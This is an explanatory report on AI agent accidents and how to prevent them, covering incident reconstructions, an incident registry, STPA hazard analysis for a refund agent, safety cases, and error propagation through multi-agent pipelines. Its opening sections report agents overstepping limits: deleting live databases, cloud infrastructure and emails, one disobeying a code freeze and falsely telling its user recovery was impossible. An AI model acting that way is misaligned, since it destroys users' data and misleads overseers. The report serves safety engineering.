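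TechTarget quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which makes missing information the cause. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, which addresses a different cause. Separation is the better single change because it works even if the agent ignores the documents. When ROGUE-AI replayed the incident with the tests on a separate database, no model deleted the live records.

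In the DataTalks.Club case, the user watched the accident happen and found each step reasonable. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes how he lost the platform that runs his online courses. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he put them in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

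Both sites then depended on Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of existing systems and began building duplicates. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

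While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare it with the current one. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed a single Terraform command to destroy what Terraform had built. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated backups.

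Fortune (2026) traced the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That was the first error, but on its own it could only have produced duplicates. If the same destroy command had run before the old state file was copied over, it would have removed the duplicates and left the courses alone. A reconstruction that stopped at the laptop would lead to the advice "copy your state file to the new computer", but copying that file is what allowed the command to destroy the live platform.

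Grigorev discovered the loss when he checked the course site and found it down. The cloud console listed a backup from 2 a.m. that he could not open. He paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he could not see. The database came back about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table held 1,943,200 rows.

Deletion protection would probably have saved the database. This setting makes the cloud service refuse to delete a database until someone turns the protection off, and Grigorev has since switched it on. He blames himself, saying he "removed the last safety layer" by leaving Terraform's commands to the agent. However, he did see the agent's proposal before the command ran. A list of what the command was about to delete would have given him a better basis for deciding than the agent's reason for running it.

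The case of OpenClaw, an assistant that can act in its user's accounts, began with an error in the harness. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness usually shortens a long session by replacing older messages with a summary. Here the summary left out an instruction from the user, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction it still had, whereas the OpenClaw assistant had lost its instruction. Writing the instruction in capitals would not have helped in either case. If the OpenClaw assistant had only had permission to read and sort emails, it could not have deleted them even after losing the instruction.

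### When the parties dispute the cause

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire's summary, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

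Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It said the interruption was brief and affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

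The two versions conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did or deny the reported deletion. If the newspaper's sources are right, the tool chose a drastic action and the access settings allowed it. Correct settings would have blocked the deletion, but a person working with the same settings probably would not have attempted it, because few engineers fix a fault by deleting the environment. Amazon is right that the settings were a cause, but on the sources' account the tool's choice was also a cause.

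Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the user. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and builders can learn more from that remedy than from the argument over blame.

Even that remedy is hard to interpret, because sources disagree about whether AWS already had a review requirement. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS required no peer review until after the incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed an existing two-person sign-off. If the sign-off did exist, AWS needed to find out how Kiro got past it rather than create a new check. Wang,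 Zhu and colleagues present their version as fact, although Amazon had publicly disputed the story.

News reports can also blame an AI agent for a failure it didn't cause. After a season of a Swedish television programme disappeared, reports blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the loss to human error. That finding changes the first error in a reconstruction, but the reconstruction must still explain why someone was able to delete a whole season.

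Smaller reporting mistakes can also mislead a builder. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but the two come from separate vendors. A reader relying on that report would think one company controlled both the agent and the database and could have fixed the problem in either.

### Why a catalogue gives no failure rate

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, is a possible source of numbers on past failures. The team searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record has a link and a word-for-word quotation to support it, but a quotation proves only that someone made a claim, and the team did not try to confirm every detail.

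The registry's 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of them harmful, cover more than language models. By the registry's breakdown, 44 involved machines acting in the physical world without generative AI, and in 10 the AI system was not the one that acted. In the remaining 38, a generative system took the action, and 34 of these caused real harm. These 38 are the relevant cases for someone building a refund agent.

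The figure of 34 out of 38 is not a failure rate, because a catalogue records only some of the failures and doesn't count how often the systems were used. The refund agent's error rate of 1 in 200 could be calculated because both the 10 wrong refunds and the 2,000 requests were known. Accidents are also reported partly because they cause harm, and an agent that deletes a test database by mistake seldom makes the news, so almost any catalogue will show a high share of harmful accidents.

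Comparisons within the catalogue can mislead in the same way. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those where a person had to approve consequential actions. This gap is weak evidence for approval because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Of the 25 records with approval, 23 are vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers published, mostly before anyone could come to harm, while 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue so that each group had the same mix of records, real harm occurred in 41% of records with approval and 45% of those with full autonomy. The adjusted figure for approval depends on very few real accidents, so it doesn't show that approval is useless.

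The totals also depend on who publishes, not only on how dangerous the agents are. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. Excluding those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from incident databases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title in two older databases and found 20 in one and 16 in the other, with only six incidents appearing in both. Kumar and colleagues warn against using overlaps like this to estimate the number of unseen cases, because the sources are not random samples and often copy one another.

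The registry's largest gaps are in the information most important for reconstructing an accident. None of its 487 records lists the tools the agent had permission to use, and for 390 of them the sources do not mention how the safeguards performed. The registry works better as an index, where a builder can look up accidents with a similar kind of agent and follow the links to the original accounts. The builder can then fill in the six entries and turn the result into a test.

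### The safeguards that were missing

In all three database losses, a usable copy still existed, though none of the owners could have known this at the time. Crane's backups looked unavailable, Grigorev's console did not show the snapshot, and Lemkin's agent told him that recovery was impossible. But Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the file accidents with a known outcome could not be fully repaired. A company that had practised restoring its data would have known within minutes whether it had its own copy and, if not, whom to call.

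In all the cases below, the agent could destroy more than its task required. Either a written instruction or a person's attention was meant to stop it, and in the PocketOS case the service that received the request had no safeguard of its own. The Kiro entries follow the disputed press reports, except for the misconfigured role, which Amazon confirms.

| Case | How the agent reached live data or systems | What stood in the way | Single change that would probably have stopped it |
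|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | Written rules for the agent | A token limited to domain changes |
| Replit | One database for testing and live use | A freeze that existed only as an instruction | Separate databases |
| DataTalks.Club | One Terraform setup for two sites | A user who found the command logical | Deletion protection on the database |
| OpenClaw | Permission to delete email | An instruction that the harness dropped | Mailbox access without deletion |
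| Kiro | A misconfigured role | Peer review, either absent or bypassed | A correctly limited role |

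## Analysing the hazards before the model is connected

The builder of a new system has to work out how an accident could happen before one does. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and it is easier to get wrong than the testing that comes later. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute accidents of modern aircraft to faults in the safety requirements, and none to a failure to check the system against them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

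The supplier of a general-purpose model can't do this analysis for its customers, because it doesn't know what they will connect the model to. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave the analysis to the company that builds the application.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's theory that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce its safety constraints. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps: name the losses and hazards, diagram who controls what, list the unsafe actions, and describe the scenarios that could lead to them. The mail-order company could do all four before it gives the refund agent a payment key.

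A loss is anything that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Here the company could lose money, and customers could go without money they are owed. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst case and that the company could prevent. The refund agent has at least two:

- H1: The company refunds more than it owes.
- H2: The company fails to pay a refund that it owes, or pays it late.

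An honest customer may return an overpayment, so H1 doesn't always end in a loss, but the company can't count on that. Engineers often use "hazard" more loosely for any dangerous condition, such as the unlimited payment key. Leveson and Thomas don't list single components as hazards and would treat the key as a cause of H1. Someone who lists the key as a hazard will fix it and may never ask how else the company could overpay.

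Each hazard then becomes a constraint. For H1, the company must not refund more than it owes. As a fallback, if it does refund too much, it must find out in time to get the money back.

The next step is a diagram of who directs what and what feedback returns, which Leveson and Thomas call a control structure. In words, from top to bottom, the refund agent's looks like this:

| Who decides | What they direct | Commands | Feedback |
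|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The refund agent | Refund rules and the payment key | The accounts, when someone goes through them |
| Model | The harness | Requests to look up an order or pay an amount | The order record, with the price in cents, and the result of each payment |
| Harness | The payment service | Payment requests, made with the key | A confirmation or an error |
| Payment service | The payment account | Transfers to customers | The balance |

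The diagram already shows a flaw. The finance manager is responsible for the refunds but learns about them only from the accounts, where the bookkeeping program enters whatever amount the agent paid. Nothing in the last column compares a payment with the price of the order.

A command in the diagram only means that someone can send it. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming it will be followed, which is also good advice when the command goes to an AI agent. The finance manager can write "never refund more than the price" into the model's instructions, but the analysis still has to cover what happens if the model issues a larger refund.

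In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe action:

| Kind | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent requests no refund when a customer is owed $40 for a broken kettle | H2 |
| Wrongly given | The agent requests $4,000 when the order cost $40 | H1 |
| Wrong timing or order | The agent requests a refund again before the result of its first request arrives | H1 |
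| Wrong duration | The finance manager leaves the payment key active after the company has stopped using the agent | H1 |

Duration applies only to commands that last. A payment is over at once, so the example uses the key instead. The entry also shows that people's actions belong in the table. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* likewise applies the method to unsafe actions by both the clinician and the diagnosis software.

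Each entry gives the actual circumstances, not what the agent believed. Writing "when it thinks the price is $4,000" would already explain the action, and the analyst might then not look for other explanations. Leveson and Thomas also keep an action on the list when a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail. They call the four kinds provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a circumstance, such as an order paid for partly with a voucher.

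### Two scenarios and the requirements they produce

The last step explains how each unsafe action could come about. For the $4,000 refund, one scenario is the familiar cents error: the order database returns 4000 without naming a unit, the model reads the number as dollars, and no later step compares the amount with the order's price. This scenario produces a requirement:

Before the system sends a refund, a program outside the model must read the order's price from the database, convert it to dollars and refuse any refund above that amount.

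The builder can test this requirement by requesting a $4,000 refund on a $40 order. The requirement doesn't cover a $40 refund for a kettle that arrived intact, so that case needs its own scenario.

The repeated refund has a different cause. The agent correctly requests $40 and the payment service sends it, but the confirmation takes longer than the harness is willing to wait. The harness reports an error, the model concludes that the refund failed, and it asks again. The customer receives $80. Every part has worked as its maker intended, and the new price check would approve both payments because each is for $40. The requirement has to connect the two requests:

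> The harness must give every request for the same refund the same reference number, and the payment service must pay only once for each number.

Some scenarios start with a correct command that is carried out wrongly. If the payment service switched to counting in cents, a correct request for 40 would pay the customer 40 cents.

Beginners often get stuck when building scenarios, the fourth step of STPA. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for them, partly so that reviewers can see which ones are missing.

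### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Fault tree analysis, one of two older alternatives to STPA, starts from one unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the refund agent, the event might be a $4,000 payment on a $40 order. With the price check in place, this happens only if the model misreads the price and the check fails. Unlike STPA, a fault tree can be used to estimate how often the event would happen. The model misreads 10 prices a day, so if the check independently failed for one request in 100, an overpayment would get through about once every ten days.

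In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team maps the workflow, predicts how each step could fail, and scores each failure for likelihood, severity and how easily someone would detect it (*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*). The mail-order company would consider the order lookup, the payment, the bookkeeping and the confirmation in turn.

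| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of known failures, with probabilities if the rates are known | Accidents in which no part fails | Measuring the failure rates |
| FMEA | Ways in which a single step can fail | Harm from interactions between steps | A team's time to go through and score every step |
| STPA | Unsafe commands and missing or late feedback | How likely each scenario is | Expert judgement, on which analysts differ |

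The repeated refund shows the difference, because nothing in it is broken and a search for failures could miss it. Still, a careful FMEA team that listed "late confirmation" might well find it. Leveson and Thomas also object that the probabilities in a fault tree require random failures, and software and people don't fail randomly. This objection seems too strict for the refund agent, because the company knows its error rate on ordinary messages, but it is sound when an attacker chooses the messages.

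Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Their handbook gives no figures to support this. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to its use. Both views could be right, since a method that is cheap for an aircraft maker may be too expensive for a small software team.

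A builder can use more than one of these methods. Of the 11 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* that used fault trees, nine also used FMEA. For an agent, it makes sense to look for scenarios with STPA and use fault trees only for the few scenarios whose rates someone has measured.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

The published case closest to the refund agent is a calendar assistant that resolves scheduling conflicts. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a user who enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works.

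Doshi and colleagues concluded from their analysis that emails must contain only essential details unless the user approves more, and that every change must promptly reach everyone invited. They turned these requirements into rules for a program outside the model. The program would block private data from emails, require one email to each attendee after a change, let those routine emails go out without confirmation, and ask the user about doubtful cases.

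They then built a formal model of the system and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed ordinary rescheduling. They did not test a real agent, and the result holds only if the labels marking data as private are correct. Rules can also conflict. For example, Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. An agent normally has to list events to find a clash, so this rule would probably also block the notices that attendees are supposed to get.

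In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger system, a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they found that a stop command could come too late because the company's decision procedure is slow or the warning is delayed. They would have missed this if they had only asked whether the company had a stop command.

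They also tried a related method that looks for harm from normal variation in people's work. They found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code, and that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice, and they say other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. The results are most useful as questions to ask about a real system. The mail-order company, for example, could ask who repeats its tests when the supplier replaces the model.

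Language models can make the analysis much cheaper. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some were useful to identify and easy to overlook, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions.

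But 50 is far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries don't meet their definition. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, and adding a dashboard that nobody looks at would remove the entry without making the app safer. Hong and colleagues noticed this weakness when they analysed their monitoring design and found that nothing ensured an operator would check it. So the low price covers the list, but people still have to judge its entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool, treating the model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call as parts of a system that can go wrong.

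### Giving every safeguard an owner

A requirement does nothing until someone builds the safeguard and keeps it working. Four parties usually share that work. The model developer trains the model, the tool maker writes the connection to something like the order database, the infrastructure provider runs services such as hosting or payments, and the deploying company puts the whole system to use. For the refund agent, the division could look like this:

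| Safeguard | Who builds it | Who sets it up and tests it | How it could go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that misreads fewer prices | Model developer | Deploying company, on its own orders | The company assumes the developer tested prices like its own |
| Prices that come with their unit | Tool maker | Tool maker | The tool maker assumes the model will work out the unit |
| A limit on the payment key | Infrastructure provider | Deploying company | The provider offers limits, and the company assumes every new key has one |
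| One payment per reference number | Infrastructure provider | Deploying company, whose harness has to reuse the number | The provider assumes that a new number means a new refund |
| The price check | Deploying company | Deploying company | The company assumes the payment service would reject an absurd amount |

Each assumption in the last column is reasonable for the party that makes it, so the gap can last until an accident. PocketOS's founder thought a token created for web domains could do nothing else, while the hosting provider left customers to choose a token with narrower permissions.

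Labels on tools can create the same kind of gap. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. According to Doshi and colleagues, the protocol has only a few optional labels, and its guidance is to treat the tools as untrusted. A company that lets its agent use every tool marked "read-only" may therefore be relying on labels that nobody has checked. Doshi and colleagues want to require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. Because a required label can still be false, they would also restrict companies to trusted vendors or have someone certify the labels.

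Safeguards also need someone to keep their settings up to date. In the public documents of AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues found access limits and lists of permitted commands, but no named owner for the policies behind them. They also found a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment, but none for reducing it. The companies may have such people without naming them publicly. A mail-order company that sells kettles might set a $100 refund limit on the key. Once the company also sells ovens, that limit will block legitimate refunds, and if nobody is responsible for the limit, an annoyed colleague may remove it.

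The deploying company should make one of its own employees responsible for each safeguard, including those a supplier builds, because only the deploying company sees all the parts together. Leveson and Thomas warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when several parties independently direct the same process, and making one person responsible for each safeguard reduces that risk. That employee needs the authority to change the safeguard and a way to see whether it works. For the price check, this means regularly sending a false $4,000 request through a test copy of the system.

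### Making the case that the system is safe enough

The last step is to decide whether to connect the agent, and a safety case sets out the grounds for that decision. The UK's defence standard defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own accidents. Regulators set the goals, and operators had to show how they met them.

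*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), developed at the University of York, adapts safety cases to AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects technical evidence with social and ethical considerations, and a grounded one builds on established practice such as hazard analysis.

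The case combines four arguments. The ethics argument justifies the trade-offs and addresses questions such as whether the refund agent is more likely to turn away customers who write poor English. The system argument covers the hazards and safeguards around the model, so the STPA results belong there. The third argument covers models trained for one purpose, and the mail-order company would need it only if it trained such a model itself, for example to detect fraud. The fourth covers the general-purpose model and would rest mostly on the supplier's tests.

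Each argument needs reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The company might claim that the agent never refunds more than the price of an order, because every payment passes the price check. Its evidence could be a hundred test requests that the check handled correctly. But if a second program also has the payment key, payments can bypass the check, and the claim fails even though every test succeeded. A reviewer can find that gap only if the company has written down, and has to defend, its assumption that every payment passes the check.

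In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that some safety cases for advanced AI lack an argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim. One published template, for example, puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They also criticise safety cases that begin only when a model is ready for release, arguing that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

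The main objection is that a safety case can become paperwork. A team that has already decided to launch can collect favourable evidence, and a reviewer can sign the document without learning anything about the risk. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan had highlighted. They also concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The critics they cite on this point include Leveson. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, objects that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

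Habli and colleagues reply that the value comes from a shared habit of thinking about safety openly and continually, and that the document alone is worth little. Feakins and colleagues add that a proper case grows out of hazard analysis and stays in use until the system is retired, so it should guide what evidence people collect. These replies address Greenblatt's objection better than they address the lack of proof. A method that works only with the right attitude is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on the attitude. Habli co-wrote both papers, so they don't independently support each other.

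The case is still worth writing if it can lead the builder to decide against launching. The mail-order company could state in advance which finding would stop the launch, such as a single test payment that gets past the price check, and have someone outside the project look for such a finding. It could also list the changes that would reopen the case, including a new model version, a new tool or a higher limit on the key.

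## Estimating how errors travel through a chain of automated steps

Hazard analysis lists the ways an error could cause harm, but it doesn't tell the builder how often an error made in one step will still be there at the end of the pipeline. The usual first estimate treats the pipeline as a chain. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no step corrects an earlier one, the whole chain succeeds with this probability:

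> P(success) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time (p = 0.99), a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time and a chain of 50 steps about 61%. For a 50-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

This estimate is sound as a warning against long chains, but it can be a very inaccurate forecast, partly because it counts every mistake as a failure. If the program that confirms refunds misspells a customer's name, the step has gone wrong but nobody has lost money. The builder should count only the errors that lead to a hazard.

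The formula also ignores shared causes. Suppose 50 steps each fail on 1% of orders, but always on the same unusual orders. The chain then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 61%. But shared causes make a series of checks less reliable than independent checks would be, because the checks miss the same errors.

Finally, some steps repair errors. If each step spoils a correct result with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability r, the share of wrong results q after step k is:

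> qₖ = (1 − r)·qₖ₋₁ + h·(1 − qₖ₋₁)

If each step has a 1% chance of making a correct result wrong (h) and a 10% chance of correcting a wrong one (r), about 91% of results are correct after 50 steps. As the chain grows, the share of wrong results levels off at h/(h + r), about 9%. A small repair rate therefore makes a large difference, but experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how much repair to expect.

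### The Hallucination Snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors after the first step, across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

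In one example, an analyst uses a false cost figure of $71.2 billion (the true figure is $63.1 billion) to calculate an 8.3% increase. A writer then attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and a reviewer approves the text because it is internally consistent. Anyone checking the final report would have to work back through the explanation and the calculation to find the wrong number.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the planted errors after step one, 60.4% after step two, 53.2% after step three and 50.9% after step four. Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewriting hides errors, but some of the drop may have occurred simply because the false figures had disappeared from the text. In their later experiment, which used a different model for the agents, 96.8% of the planted figures were present after step one and 60.7% remained in the final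 reports, even though nothing had checked them. A report without the false figure can still be wrong, because a ratio calculated from that figure may remain.

That later experiment compared three arrangements:

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Gates after every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
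| Rated consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's comparison doesn't support their inference that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their end check only detected errors after the last agent had finished, and nothing was done with the reports it flagged. The 2.3-point difference from having no checks is therefore probably due to chance. A fairer test would have held back every flagged report or returned it to the first step. In the first experiment, a program that compared figures with reference data still detected 67.1% of the errors after step four, so an end check that could block reports might have done well.

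Similar caution applies to the consistency ratings. The powerless end check appears to raise consistency by 0.28 points, which is more than the 0.23 points by which the gates appear to lower it.

The gates removed most of the errors by comparing each figure with reference data and accepting differences of up to 2%, but many businesses lack such data. The mail-order company could check refund amounts this way, since it has the price of every order, but it has no record of whether a kettle really arrived broken. Without reference data, a company would have to rely on something like a model judge, and detection rates vary widely between models. At step one, the best of five judges detected 87.0% of the errors, more than the first gate did, but the worst detected only 51.4%. All five missed errors in dollar amounts more often than errors in percentages, probably because a wrong cost figure can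 still look plausible.

The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models, and Singh and Pawar did not plant any small errors. The rates may be quite different in a pipeline built today, but one practical finding probably still applies. The gates intervened 266 times and rejected a correct value only once, but in 87 cases the next agent left a gap where the right figure should have gone. A gate that has the correct value should insert it directly instead of relying on an agent.

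### Why the checks do not multiply

The three gates, taken separately, missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar multiply these escape rates and predict that 10.6% of errors survive. They measured 16.2%. The prediction looks fairly close because two mistakes in it partly cancel out.

The three gates together caught 76.9% of the planted errors, whereas independent gates would have caught about 89%. The gate after step one caught 75.4% on its own, so the other two added only 1.5 points. Those two caught about 6% of the errors that passed the first gate, compared with the 57% expected if the gates were independent. At least 6.9% of all the planted errors passed every gate but did not appear in the final reports. The formula doesn't account for the overlap between gates or for errors that disappear without being caught.

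The overlap makes sense because all three gates ran the same program on the same reference data. Singh and Pawar blame their misses on rounding and format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". A program that can't match a format at one gate will probably fail to match it at the next.

Using several models as judges reduces this problem less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models gave a wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The effective number of independent judges depends on how many there are (k) and on the average correlation between their errors (φ):

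> effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Variety still helps a little, since the error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in training seed, but averaged 0.24 between different models.

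A second check is more useful when it relies on different evidence. If two models both read "4000" in the order record, both may mistake it for dollars. A program that looks up the amount the customer originally paid in the payment service's records doesn't depend on how either model reads that number.

### Chains that repair errors

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found that errors shrank along the chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The agents corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as errors, made 7% worse and deleted most of the rest.

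The fall in the score probably overstates the repair. The published averages for each model match the averages for each position to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and Llama-3-70B always wrote third. The lower score at the end could therefore be due to Llama as much as to the chain. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.42 when it wrote first, so some repair seems to be real. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the chains of three, partly because agents also removed or spoiled correct claims.

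Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, found that how many early errors later steps repair depends on the task. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on it and a critic reviewed it. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner gave a wrong first answer in 213 of 526 cases, but only about 84 final answers were wrong. On logic puzzles, 162 of 566 first answers were wrong, as were about 136 final answers. After counting the correct answers they spoiled, the later steps reduced the number of wrong answers by roughly 60% on the exam questions and 16% on the logic puzzles.

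In both of these studies, the later agents had access to the original question, but in the financial pipeline they had only the previous agent's text. The errors planted there were also in figures from company filings, which a model can't deduce, whereas it may well be able to explain photosynthesis correctly without a source. These two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. A model can't deduce an order's price either, so each step that uses it should receive the order record as well as the previous step's version of the price.

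Barrak also compared simple pipelines with ones that had *structured handoffs*, in which each agent has a fixed role and passes on its answer in a consistent, validated format. Accuracy on programming questions rose from 61% to 98% when the same Claude model filled all three roles. On the logic puzzles, accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +3.8 points, according to the study's results table. Because roles, format and validation changed together, it isn't clear which helped.

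The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a simple single model, and the typical response time rose from about 2 seconds to as much as 25. They also had little advantage over the best model working alone:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Best structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Programming questions | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 84.5% | 85.2% |

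The questions were short and the models were older, so longer jobs may benefit more from separate steps. Still, before adding gates to a pipeline, the builder should find out whether one good model could replace several steps.

### Branches, hubs and loops

In a straight line, each agent reads one predecessor. Many systems instead have a manager that directs several workers (a star) or agents that all read one another's messages (a mesh). Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe how a false claim spreads through such systems with a model similar to those for epidemics:

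> sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t. The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message from an agent holding the claim persuades its reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in several layouts and fitted the model to the results:

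| Layout | β | δ | Share of agents relying on the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Line with links between neighbours | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A single message is least likely to persuade an agent in the mesh, but each agent there receives many. If four agents repeat the claim and each has an independent 37% chance of persuading the recipient, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. Agents hardly ever dropped the claim in any layout.

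Xie and colleagues derive from the model that a small error starts to multiply when β·ρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly messages feed back into it. This condition is a useful warning sign for systems with loops. In a straight chain of agents, ρ is zero because no message ever returns, so the condition is never met even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

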